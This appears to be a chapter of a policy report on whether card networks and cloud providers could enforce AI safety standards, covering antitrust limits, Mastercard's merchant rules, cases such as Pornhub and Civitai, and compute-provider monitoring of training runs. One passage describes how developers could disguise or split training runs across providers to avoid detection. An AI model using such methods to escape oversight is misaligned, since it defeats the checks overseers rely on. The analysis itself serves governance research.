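Suppliers acting together as gatekeepers have the most influence when their customers have nowhere else to go, but that is also when a joint refusal to supply them is most likely to be illegal.

A joint standard is safer than a joint refusal if it is set honestly. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) involved an electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. A company asked the private association behind the code to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The country's largest producer of steel tubing for wires recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that didn't sell electrical products.

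A jury found the producer liable and awarded $3.8 million in damages, before tripling, although it also found that the producer had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly on a genuine belief that plastic tubing was unsafe. The Supreme Court decided only that the producer couldn't claim the protection antitrust law gives to people who lobby governments. But it also explained that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedures prevent members from using the standards against competitors. Most lower courts had therefore judged such standards under the rule of reason.

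The card brands' division of labour fits these cases fairly well. They share a technical standard but enforce it separately, and their penalties have differed. Cannon and McCormack wrote around the end of 2009 that Visa's rules allowed a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation, while Mastercard's limit was $10,000 to $25,000, depending on the merchant's size.

Separate decisions are safer because section 1 applies only to agreements. In 1998 the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the automatic rule against boycotts did not apply to a single buyer's choice between suppliers, even if the buyer had no ordinary competitive reason for that choice. The same logic should help a single card brand that refuses a merchant. Merchants also don't normally compete with the brand, so it is hard to argue that Visa refused a shop to get rid of a rival. A supplier would have a weaker defence if it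 competed with the customer it refused, and some cloud providers do compete with AI developers.

Companies that act separately still face some antitrust risk. A court may infer an agreement from private discussions followed by matching refusals, and a company with a monopoly can face claims over decisions it makes alone. Mastercard's MATCH database looks safer because an acquirer may still sign a merchant on the list. A rule that required every acquirer to refuse listed merchants would look more like the Guild's red cards.

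Competing suppliers could therefore ask independent experts to write a safety standard, publish it, and each decide alone whether to require it. They should not agree in advance to refuse to supply anyone who fails it. Without such an agreement, no supplier can be sure the others will require the standard, so each needs its own reason to enforce it. The card brands had such a reason because fraud hurt the issuers on every network.

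### The accountability objection

Critics object that private enforcers have much of a government's power but few of its restraints. A public regulator usually gets its authority from elected legislators and answers to courts, whereas a card brand interprets its own rules, investigates violations and sets the penalty. Cannon and McCormack call Visa and Mastercard "prosecutor, judge, and jury", and add that merchants never sign the rules directly. They also point out that the brands may have no evidence of a breach beyond fraud patterns.

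If a merchant has no practical alternative to Visa and Mastercard, the brands can enforce their rules, but the merchant's consent to those rules doesn't mean very much. A brand would therefore have a weak defense in saying that merchants agreed to the rules when they chose to accept cards.

The problem extends beyond data security. A payment company that can exclude careless shops can also exclude lawful businesses it finds embarrassing. EFF, an American digital rights group, criticises payment companies for using handshake deals, undocumented policies and blacklists to control what people do online.

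Being able to enforce a rule doesn't settle who should enforce it. In *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters*, MacCarthy (2010) argues that payment companies have shown they can control specific illegal activities online. But he rejects the view that the law should make them responsible just because they can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. He would also ask whether the market has failed, the benefits exceed the costs, and the burden is fair. As a former senior vice president at Visa, he had seen these burdens from the company's side, but the same questions are useful when a company volunteers to enforce a rule.

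A right of appeal is one possible safeguard. Mastercard offers one to banks but not to merchants, and decides the appeals itself. An outside arbitrator who heard merchants directly would be a better check. American antitrust law doesn't generally require even a hearing, as the Supreme Court explained in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* when it discussed a 1963 case against the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their direct telephone lines to an outside broker, without telling him why or letting him respond. The exchange lost because Congress had authorised it to regulate its members and, in the court's view, could not have meant it to do so unfairly. A gatekeeper that relies only on contracts isn't bound by such a statute, so its customers have to bargain for a hearing.

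Published rules are easier to provide. They let merchants predict what will happen to them and let a court check whether the brand followed its own procedure. Around 2009, Cannon and McCormack complained that Visa's website warned of fines but was vague about their size. Visa now publishes the size of fines for breaking its incident procedure, but it still keeps some security rules out of the public version of its rules.

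Merchants also need some influence over the rules. PCI SSC invites comments on drafts, but this mostly helps those with the time and staff to respond. Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews about international standards for accounting and manufactured products. They concluded that influence depends on learning about proposals early and presenting a united position. A national retailers' association can do both much more easily than thousands of separate cafés.

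Public oversight could protect merchants that can't protect themselves. Van Loo worries that badly designed private enforcement will create a large area of unaccountable authority. But he argues that large companies are easier for a public agency to supervise than a new class of inspectors, because agencies already regulate large companies. These companies may also respond more to public concerns, since they often sell directly to consumers.

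A public agency could oversee how card brands exclude merchants while leaving the security standard to the industry. It could require a brand to give reasons for each exclusion, allow an outside appeal, and publish how many merchants it excludes each year. This would slow enforcement somewhat, though a brand could still suspend a merchant immediately in an emergency and hold a hearing afterwards. Fair procedures could also reduce a gatekeeper's legal costs, because a customer that has seen the evidence and had a chance to answer it is probably less likely to sue.

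## Whether payment networks could discipline AI developers

Card brands already control what merchants sell and how they protect card data. In 2025, pressure from payment companies led two AI image services to restrict what their users could make, and one of them lost card payments anyway. Similar pressure would probably do little to make a frontier developer safer. A payment company can recognise an illegal image, but it can learn almost nothing from a payment about whether a model is dangerous. Large business customers also often pay by invoice rather than by card.

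### Mastercard's rule on illegal and brand-damaging sales

Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 forbids merchants to submit any payment that is illegal or that, in Mastercard's "sole discretion", may damage its goodwill or reflect badly on its trademarks. A sale violates the rule if it breaks an applicable law, if the product is patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value, or if it involves any other material that Mastercard deems unacceptable.

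The June 2026 edition of the rule explicitly covers AI-generated images, and its examples of offensive material include an unauthorised synthetic depiction of a real person. The earlier wording, quoted in a reader's comment under GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025), mentioned neither, so Mastercard seems to have added them within the past year or so.

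The rule is broad enough as written that Mastercard could probably declare an untested AI model brand-damaging. It is harder to say whether Mastercard would want to, or how it would know which models to refuse.

Mastercard enforces the rule through its Business Risk Assessment and Mitigation programme (BRAM). A case starts with a referral, which can come from the police, a copyright owner, an industry group, a cardholder or Mastercard's own staff. According to Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), the company first confirms that the business takes its cards and checks for a violation. If it finds one, it notifies the acquirer.

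Suppose a fashion house reports that the coat shop is selling counterfeits, and Mastercard notifies the shop's acquirer. The acquirer has five business days to respond with a plan to fix the problem and with records including the merchant agreement and up to a year of monthly sales figures. If the police had referred the case, the acquirer would have had only two business days. An incomplete answer can lead to further fines.

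The fine for the violation itself is $200,000 per merchant. If the acquirer can show by clear and convincing evidence that the practice began less than 80 days before the notice, Mastercard may charge $2,500 a day instead. Mastercard may also reduce the fine if the acquirer acted quickly, and the reduction is larger if the acquirer had hired an approved firm to monitor its merchants' websites.

| What the acquirer did | Long-running violation | Violation that lasted 30 days |
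|---|---|---|
| Did not stop the sales within two business days | $200,000 | $75,000 |
| Stopped them in time, without approved monitoring | $150,000 | $56,250 |
| Stopped them in time, with approved monitoring | $50,000 | $18,750 |
| Found and stopped them before Mastercard noticed | $0 | $0 |

These reductions give acquirers a good reason to look for violations themselves. The monitoring firm must check a merchant's entire website, including members-only pages, and report any suspected violation to the acquirer within five business days. Routine PCI DSS checks of small merchants are much weaker, but a monitoring firm has an easier job than a security assessor because anyone who visits a merchant's website can see what it sells.

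A $200,000 fine wouldn't worry a frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue, but Mastercard can also add the merchant to the MATCH list and order an audit of the acquirer. The acquirer may then decide that keeping the merchant as a customer isn't worth the trouble.

### Merchants that must register first

Mastercard requires an acquirer to register a merchant before handling its payments if the merchant sells adult content, gambling, prescription drugs, tobacco or cryptocurrency online. The same requirement applies to several other categories, including some file-storage sites and high-risk securities dealers. The February 2025 edition of Mastercard's rules has no category for AI services.

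The acquirer must describe what the merchant sells, name its owners, and certify that it has investigated the business in good faith. Mastercard may fine an acquirer up to $10,000 for failing to register a merchant. If the acquirer ignores a warning for ten days, it can owe another $5,000 a month for up to three months, then $25,000 a month until it complies.

Online gambling companies in the United States face the strictest checks. Each needs Mastercard's approval before it can take payments, and a qualified independent firm must certify that its systems verify customers' age and location and are designed to keep the business within the law. Mastercard doesn't accept a certificate from the merchant, its acquirer or anyone else with an interest in the business. This is stricter than Mastercard's data security rule, which lets even the largest retailers use their own employees as assessors.

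A similar rule for AI would require a developer to show a certificate from an independent certifier before it could sell subscriptions by card. Mastercard wouldn't have to invent the procedure, but it would need a standard for the certifier to apply. The gambling certificate relies on existing law about who may bet and where. For many of the dangers of advanced AI, the law draws no equally clear line between safe and unsafe models.

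Registration has also become more expensive. Mastercard doubled the yearly charge per merchant from $500 to $1,000 in May 2026 and introduced a $50,000 yearly licence for acquirers that serve these merchants (*New and Updated Specialty Merchant Registration Program Fees*, 2025). The changes cover the United States and much of the world outside Europe. Since June, Mastercard has also charged 2 cents plus 0.1% of each payment. For a merchant with 200,000 payments of $50 a year, the acquirer would pay $14,000 in these fees on top of the registration charge.

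The licence costs $500 per merchant for an acquirer with 100 such merchants, but $25,000 per merchant for an acquirer with two. Small acquirers will probably drop these merchants or charge them much more. A registration category for AI could therefore leave start-ups with few banks to choose from, while the cost would barely affect a large developer.

### Pornhub and the adult-content rules of 2021

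In December 2020, the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof reported that Pornhub, one of the world's largest pornography sites, hosted videos of rape and child abuse. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard blocked their cards on the site. Pornhub had already announced that only verified users could upload videos, and a few days after the cutoff it removed millions of videos from unverified accounts.

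The card brands probably deserve some credit for this, but it's hard to say how much, because Pornhub was also facing public anger and possible lawsuits. The case shows that the brands can act within days against a very large website. However, they depended on a newspaper to make the problem urgent, even though their rules had forbidden illegal sales for years.

Mastercard then wrote detailed rules for the whole adult industry. The company's *Protecting our network, protecting you* explained that anyone with a smartphone and a Wi-Fi connection could now upload content. Acquirers would therefore have to certify that sellers of adult content could block and remove illegal material.

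A site that lets users upload adult content must now do the following:

- check each uploader's government identification
- require uploaders to keep written consent from everyone shown and verify their age
- review all content before publishing it
- be able to monitor live video and remove it in real time

All online adult merchants, whether or not they host user uploads, must resolve complaints within seven business days. If someone in a video asks for its removal and the site maintains that the person's consent is valid, the site must pay for a neutral body to decide. The site must also send its acquirer a monthly report on flagged content and complaints, and Mastercard can ask the acquirer for a temporary account to inspect pages behind a paywall.

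These rules look much more like a safety standard than PCI DSS does. An AI equivalent might require testing before release, reports of serious incidents, and access for outside inspectors. The procedures would be similar, but the checks would be harder. A moderator can usually see whether a video has the right paperwork, while a tester who spends a month failing to get a model to help with a biological weapon still can't be sure that someone else won't succeed.

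Critics argue that the adult-content rules hurt the people they should protect. In August 2023, a coalition of civil liberties groups, sex workers' organisations and others asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate. ACLU's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) calls the policy an unfair business practice that causes substantial harm to sex workers and has no demonstrable benefit. Outsiders can't easily test the claim about benefits, because the monthly reports go to acquirers and Mastercard doesn't require anyone to publish them. The benefits of AI safety rules enforced by a payment company could easily be just as hard to test.

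Legal risk also pushed the card brands to act. In July 2022, a federal judge in California let claims against Visa proceed in a lawsuit by a woman whose video, filmed when she was a child, had appeared on Pornhub. The following week, Visa and Mastercard suspended payments for advertising on the site. The brands had stopped viewers from paying by card more than a year and a half earlier, but advertisers could still do so until then.

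### Who made Steam and itch.io remove games

In July 2025, Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam, removed certain adult games. Later that month, the smaller shop itch.io hid its adult content from search. Collective Shout, a group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls in media, had been pressing payment companies to act. The companies involved disagreed about who had demanded the changes.

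| Company | Its account |
|---|---|
| Mastercard | It had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and it allows all lawful purchases |
| Valve | Payment processors rejected its policy of selling legal games, and cited Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand |
| itch.io | It acted to protect its relationship with its payment partners, which the campaign had targeted |

Mastercard gave its account in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), and Valve replied in a statement to GamingOnLinux the same day. Valve added that it had asked to speak to Mastercard directly, but that Mastercard had communicated only with the processors and their acquiring banks. The itch.io account comes from JikGuard's *Valve pushes back after Mastercard denies quashing adult content on game platforms* (2025). Itch.io soon began listing some free adult games again, which makes sense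 if payments were the problem.

Mastercard's and Valve's accounts could both be true, because Mastercard's rule could have caused the removals even if Mastercard ordered none. Gatekeeper liability can cause excessive enforcement of this kind. A processor that earns a few hundred dollars from sales of an adult game has little reason to risk a $200,000 fine if Mastercard might object to the game.

Mastercard's claim to allow all lawful purchases is harder to accept, because its own rule lets it refuse lawful products that it finds offensive, and the processors relied on that part of the rule. Mastercard could have settled the matter by telling acquirers that the games were acceptable.

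Vague rules would be even more of a problem in AI. If Mastercard banned "unsafe" models without defining the term, acquirers would have to guess which models it covered, and they would probably drop small developers with unusual products before well-known ones.

### Pressure on AI image services

Civitai is a website where people share AI models and use them to generate images and videos. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs the site and that people have used it to make sexual images without the subjects' consent.

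In May 2025, Civitai banned some types of adult content and restricted images of real people to satisfy its payment processor, but the processor dropped the site anyway. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) explained that some payment companies consider generative AI sites high-risk, especially if they allow adult content, even when that content is legal and moderated. The processor ended service a day earlier than announced, without warning.

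Civitai kept its new rules because specialist processors wouldn't begin talks without them. It then banned all content depicting real people, although *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* quotes a statement in which the company also blamed stricter regulation. The threat of losing card payments therefore changed what an AI company allowed on its site, making this one of the clearest examples of a payment company influencing the AI industry.

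The cutoff didn't put Civitai out of business. The company told users it had enough money to last months, sold yearly memberships before the deadline, and planned to accept cryptocurrency and direct bank transfers within about a week. Civitai later described a separate site, Civitai Green, which takes cards and excludes sexual content. The original site still lets users generate sexual images, but they must pay with a different on-site currency.

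A frontier developer could respond in much the same way, by selling a heavily restricted model to consumers by card and a more powerful one to businesses by invoice. The card brand would have kept sales of the more powerful model off its network without making that model any safer.

Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, restricted pornographic content and depictions of celebrities in July 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the site called the change temporary and attributed it to pressure from payment processors. Creators of models for this kind of content were running out of easy places to host them. This suggests that payment companies are most effective when they pressure several similar sites at once, because users can't then switch to another.

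In August 2025, the attorneys general of 47 US states and territories asked large payment companies to go further and deny service to sellers of tools that make sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). The request had no legal force of its own, but a payment company takes some risk by ignoring most of the country's attorneys general. The request resembles the informal government pressure that Tusikov found behind much private enforcement against online piracy.

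Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a more relevant case for frontier developers. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. X at first limited the image tool on its platform to paying subscribers. Neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to have publicly cut X off, though they may have applied pressure in private. Small image sites, by contrast, had lost card payments or changed their rules over similar content the year before.

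Mastercard also tightened its monitoring for scams in 2026. According to Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*, acquirers must now scan a new merchant's website before handling any payments. They must also investigate warning signs within 72 hours, such as a sharp fall in the share of payments that issuers approve. The full requirements took effect on 24 July. This monitoring suits a payment network because scams leave traces in payment data, but an AI model that can help someone attack a power grid could have ordinary subscribers and few disputed payments.

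### Payments made by AI agents

Card brands are writing rules for AI, mostly to cover AI agents that make purchases. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as finding and buying a pair of running shoes for under $100. If it buys a $400 pair instead, the customer may dispute the payment, and someone has to bear the loss.

In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International announced that they would develop a shared "know your agent" framework. It is meant to let different companies' systems for identifying agents work together, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026). The name echoes "know your customer", the rule that banks must verify their customers' identities. Visa and Mastercard have also released products for managing the risks of agents, as Adams reports in *Payment giants battle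 the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026). In November, Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

Some banks prefer to keep agents out for now. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. He cited security risks, according to Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (2026). Abdullahi's *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (2026) found that other large American banks were restricting agents too.

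A month later, JPMorgan was also blocking agents from shopping with card numbers that customers had given them. But PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) also reports that agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The payment processor Stripe could also complete agents' purchases with a one-time virtual card, although merchants complained that it cost more to accept. JPMorgan's customers could therefore use another bank's card, so the block gave AI developers only a limited reason to change their agents.

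Payment companies have a strong reason to police purchases by AI agents, because issuers and merchants bear the cost of mistaken or fraudulent payments. The companies can also see each payment and trace it to an account. Most of the conditions that make card security enforceable therefore apply to these purchases too.

But these rules concern who the agent is and whether the customer authorised the payment, not whether its underlying model is safe. A properly identified agent could make a valid payment for running shoes even if its model gives detailed instructions for making nerve gas. An agent built on a very safe model would fail the check if it lacked the right credentials.

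The brands could later use the framework for more than identity. Once they have a register of agents, they could record which model each one runs on and refuse models that are easy to trick into making payments. A developer would then have to protect its model against one kind of manipulation to keep it in use for online shopping, and some of that work might make the model more secure in other ways. Such a policy would do much less about dangers unrelated to payments, and nothing about models that a developer uses only internally.

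### How much a frontier developer could lose

A developer's exposure to the card brands depends on how its customers pay. Consumers who subscribe on its website usually use a card. Those who subscribe through a phone app often pay Apple or Google, which passes on the developer's share. Large businesses tend to pay invoices by bank transfer, and some buy access through a cloud provider.

The mix of consumer and business revenue differs between companies. In October 2024, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that about 75% of its revenue came from consumer subscriptions. Anthropic has earned most of its revenue from businesses. Friar said in January 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion, and Anthropic put its own at $14 billion in February. Both companies are growing so fast that these figures are already old, and neither figure measures how much customers paid by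 card.

Suppose two developers each earn $20 billion a year, one mainly from consumers and the other mainly from businesses. The splits below are invented, and so is the assumption that half of card-paying customers would find another way to pay after a cutoff.

| | Consumer-focused | Business-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Cards on the developer's website | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| App stores | $4 billion | $1 billion |
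| Invoices and cloud contracts | $7 billion | $16 billion |
| Yearly loss if every card brand cuts it off | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 22.5% | 7.5% |

A loss of $4.5 billion would hurt any company. A card brand could put up to another $4 billion at risk for the consumer-focused developer if it also pressed Apple and Google to stop selling the developer's subscriptions, much as processors pressed Valve over games on Steam. But Apple and Google would be harder to pressure because they are far more valuable to a card brand than any game store.

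The threat's effect also depends on how likely a cutoff seems. Suppose a safety standard would cost each developer $500 million a year, mostly by delaying new models. Even if all the lost revenue were profit, the consumer-focused developer would save money by complying only if it saw more than an 11% chance of a cutoff each year. For the business-focused developer, the threshold would be 33%. Since the brands don't seem to have publicly cut off any frontier developer, both companies would probably put the risk much lower.

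A single card brand would have even less influence. If Mastercard handled 30% of the consumer-focused developer's card payments and 80% of the affected customers switched to another card, the developer would lose $540 million a year. Following the standard would be worthwhile only if the developer thought a cutoff was at least about 93% likely. The business-focused developer would lose only $180 million, so it would rather lose Mastercard than comply.

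Visa and Mastercard would therefore have to act at about the same time, but the law on boycotts makes it risky for them to agree to do so. They would be safer cutting off the developer after separate investigations, as they did with Pornhub.

Smaller AI companies are much more vulnerable to losing card payments. A start-up that earns 90% of its revenue from $20 monthly subscriptions may not survive two months without them. Payment companies could therefore make many small firms follow a safety standard while having little influence over the few companies that train the most capable models.

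### The fair-banking order

American policy has also turned against banks that refuse lawful customers. On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, against "politicized or unlawful debanking", which includes restricting a customer's financial services because of lawful business activities that the provider disfavours for political reasons. The order told federal bank regulators to stop using reputation risk as a reason to press banks about their customers. It also told them to identify banks with past or current policies of such debanking and take action against them, which could include fines.

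In October 2025, two of these regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a rule to stop their examiners from penalising banks over reputation risk. In December, the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted lawful industries or subjected them to extra review between 2020 and 2023. Its examples included firearms, coal mining and adult entertainment.

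The order is aimed mainly at banks. Visa and Mastercard aren't banks, but they enforce their rules through acquirers, and many acquirers are banks. If Mastercard told an acquirer to drop an AI developer because an unsafe model might damage Mastercard's brand, the acquirer would be acting on something very close to reputation risk, which regulators have told their examiners to stop considering.

An acquiring bank could argue that the refusal wasn't political. Its case would be good if the developer had failed a published technical test and the bank faced real losses, but weaker if the standard went beyond the law on a question that divides politicians, as many AI safety questions do. Even if the bank expected to win, it might not want to fight its own regulator over one customer.

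The order leaves more room for action against illegal content. Publishing a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent has been a federal crime since May 2025, so a bank that drops a site for selling such images isn't refusing a lawful business. The political limit on private enforcement is therefore strictest where enforcement would add most, in cases where no law yet requires the developer to be careful.

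### The conditions applied to card brands

Card brands meet some of the seven conditions for private enforcement better than most suppliers would.

| Condition | Card brands and frontier developers |
|---|---|
| The service has few substitutes | Partly met: true for many consumers, but not for large business contracts |
| The gatekeeper bears the harm | Mostly unmet |
| Someone can see breaches and trace them | Met for illegal images on public sites, rarely for dangerous abilities |
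| Someone can check compliance | Unmet without outside testers |
| Sanctions are graduated | Met: fines, audits, registration and listing |
| No single customer is too large to lose | Largely met for the brands, less so for acquirers |
| Rival gatekeepers apply the same rule | Possible, but the brands can't safely agree on it |

The card brands could cut off a large AI developer without losing much current revenue. If they keep 0.2% of each payment, the consumer-focused developer's $9 billion in card sales earns them a combined $18 million a year, a tiny amount for companies of their size. They may still hesitate, because they want AI agents to pay by card, and the largest developers will help decide how those agents pay. A brand that cut off one of these developers could lose future business worth far more than $18 million.

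A more serious problem is that payment networks lack a financial reason to act. Issuers do have some interest in safe models, since a criminal might use AI to steal card data. But nobody could easily tell which model the thief had used, and cutting off its developer wouldn't stop the next thief from using a different one. In a disaster such as an engineered epidemic, a card brand would suffer along with everyone else, but no contract would make it pay for the damage.

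Scandal can partly replace this missing incentive, as it did with Pornhub. But scandals come after the harm, and they draw attention to things people can see. Sexual images are easy to recognise and embarrassing to profit from. A developer that skips a test for dangerous abilities may cause no visible harm for years, and a card brand would have little reason to check whether the test was run.

A card network could hire testers, or require an independent certificate as it does for online gambling. This would partly solve the problem of checking compliance, but Visa and Mastercard know much less about AI than about card fraud, so they would have to rely almost entirely on someone else's standard. They would also have to defend that standard to angry customers, acquirers and bank regulators, and would gain little even if it worked.

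Payment networks are therefore a poor choice to lead the enforcement of AI safety standards. They are better suited to cutting off services that sell illegal images and to making agents' payments secure. If an independent body wrote a credible safety standard, acquirers could ask developers opening an account for proof of compliance, much as they ask gambling companies for a licence. For a large developer, the main effect would be slightly more embarrassment if it failed the standard.

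## Whether cloud providers could enforce safety terms

A card brand can only interfere with an AI developer's sales, but a cloud provider can stop the developer from training a model. The provider can also see roughly how much computing power each customer uses, though normally not whether a customer's model is dangerous. The public terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't require developers to have a safety framework or an outside audit. All three companies also own shares in developers they would have to police, and some of the largest developers run their own data centres.

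### Four roles for compute providers

Frontier developers train their models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which sit close together so that they can exchange data quickly. Building a data centre of this size costs billions of dollars, so many developers rent space in one from a compute provider. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute providers could take on four roles:

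- As securers, they protect their data centres and networks so that nobody steals or disrupts a model.
- As record keepers, they store basic facts about who used how much computing power.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether customers describe their work truthfully.
- As enforcers, they slow down, suspend or cut off customers that break the rules.

Providers already do much of the first two jobs. Heim and colleagues think the usual protection can stop opportunistic thieves if the customer also takes precautions, but it can't stop government-backed hackers.

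*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a version of the verifier's role based on banks' know-your-customer rule. A provider would check the identity of any customer whose use of computing power passed a threshold, keep records, and report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. One advantage over controlling chip sales is that a provider can end rented access at any time, but can't recall a chip once it has been exported.

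Both proposals rely on law. Egan and Heim want the US government to set the threshold, define the high-risk profiles and require providers to take part. Heim and colleagues used President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as their case study. The order directed the Commerce Department to make providers report foreign customers that trained very large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

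If only contracts are available, a provider can still secure its buildings, keep records and ask customers who they are. It can also write its own safety rules and cut off customers that break them, as Heim and colleagues briefly mention. But it would have to choose the threshold itself, and rivals could choose a higher one or none. It would also be less free to tell the government what it found. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises not to disclose customers' content to any government or third party unless the law requires it.

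Nobody would check the provider either. An acquirer that fails to monitor its merchants can expect a fine from Visa or Mastercard, but no comparable body oversees cloud providers. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks, whistleblower protection and perhaps licences for the providers, all of which need a government.

### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

Compute providers collect a lot of information to bill customers and keep their machines running. Heim and colleagues compared the published privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them to find out how much of this information could help with oversight.

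| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| About the customer | Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes, but customers can fake much of it |
| For billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly fake it |
| About the whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, though customers can disguise their work at some cost in speed |
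| About each machine | How busy its chips and memory are | Some providers collect it |
| About the work itself | Code, training data | Normally no |

The billing data alone gives an upper limit on the size of a training run:

maximum operations = number of chips × peak speed × time

Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days if the chips worked at 34% of their peak speed. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Chips often run at less than half their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The estimate of 60,000 seems high. The H100's advertised peak is about 990 trillion operations a second for the number format commonly used in training, and at 34% of that speed, about 38,000 chips could finish the run in 90 days. Either way, very few customers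 rent on this scale, so a provider can ignore almost all of its customers.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A large training run keeps them steadily busy, produces regular traffic between machines and exchanges little data with the internet. A model answering customers' questions produces a different pattern. Researchers have trained software to recognise these patterns, and in one test it distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy.

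Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider used a detector with that error rate on 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 were frontier training runs. It would catch nine or ten of them but wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Filtering by size first would remove many false alarms, and the provider could ask the customers still flagged what they were doing.

Some customers might lie about their work and disguise it, either by changing its pattern or by splitting a run between providers so that each saw only part of it, as money launderers split large deposits. Providers could catch this by comparing records, but because they are competitors, exchanging information about customers could raise antitrust problems. Egan and Heim therefore ask the US government for guidance on what the law allows.

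None of these measurements shows whether a model is safe, so someone has to test it. Two developers could use the same chips for the same number of days and draw the same power, and only one of their models might be dangerous.

Confidential computing might eventually let a developer prove to its cloud provider that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, without showing anyone the model. The chip runs a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read, then produces a proof of what ran. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated these methods for ordinary commercial use. Even a perfect proof would be only as informative as the test, and a developer could choose an easy test.

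### One training run, from contract to completion

Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip per hour, for a total of $240 million. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, close to that of an H100, and runs at 40% of that speed. The contract requires a certificate of good security before the training run starts, notice when the run passes 10²⁶ operations, and an outside test for dangerous abilities on day 75.

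| Time | What happens | What the provider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | The developer hands over its certificate | The developer's identity, and whether the certificate is genuine |
| Day 0 | The developer gets access | Number and type of chips, and how they are connected |
| Day 24 | The run would have passed 10²⁶ operations by now if every chip worked at full speed | Billing records |
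| Day 58 | The run actually passes 10²⁶ operations | Measurements of chip activity, backed up by power use |
| Day 75 | The test is due | Whether a report arrived and who signed it, but not whether the test was any good |
| Day 100 | Training ends | A change in activity and traffic |
| Day 101 | The developer copies the model to its own servers | The amount of data leaving, but not what it contains |

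The provider can check the notice clause fairly well, because the duty to give notice depends on a quantity it already measures. It has to trust someone else's work for the certificate and the test, as an acquirer trusts a PCI DSS assessor.

The provider has the most influence in the middle of the run. If the report doesn't arrive on day 75, the provider can pause the job. Each day of the pause delays the model's release and costs the developer $2.4 million in rent if it must keep paying. A pause is a milder sanction than termination because it destroys nothing as long as the provider keeps the saved copies of the model.

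By day 101, the cloud provider has lost much of this influence. A finished model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at two bytes each, would take up 4 terabytes. The developer could copy it in less than six minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. The developer would still need many chips to serve the model to millions of customers, but it could rent those elsewhere.

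Models also gain much of their capability from further training after the main run. This includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favor the behavior that earned high scores. Because this training alternates between generating answers and updating the model, it may look partly like ordinary customer use. A term that applied only to a single very large run would not cover it.

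### What AWS, Microsoft and Google require today

The public terms of the three largest cloud providers contain many rules about AI, but most concern people who use the provider's own AI services. A frontier developer that rents chips and runs its own software mainly has to follow the general acceptable-use rules.

AWS has kept the same acceptable-use policy since July 2021. The policy forbids customers to use AWS services for illegal activity, inciting violence, child exploitation, breaking into computers and sending spam. Its closest provision to a safety-framework requirement is that AWS may consider a customer's processes for preventing prohibited activity when deciding whether the customer broke the policy.

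AWS has a separate policy, last updated in January 2025, for the AI services it provides, including other companies' models. Customers may not use these services for deliberate disinformation, for example, or to let a weapon kill without human authorisation. Those who use them for important decisions, such as medical diagnosis, must assess the risks and put suitable testing and human oversight in place. If AWS asks, customers must also give it information about their intended uses and their compliance.

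Microsoft asks for more in its code of conduct for enterprise AI services. The April 2025 version requires customers to test their applications "thoroughly, continuously" and keep them under human oversight. A customer that builds a system able to act on its own must let people monitor it and intervene. These duties cover applications built with Microsoft's AI services, not developers' own models. If Microsoft extended them to those models, it would have the beginnings of a safety standard, but no outsider has to confirm that the customer did the testing.

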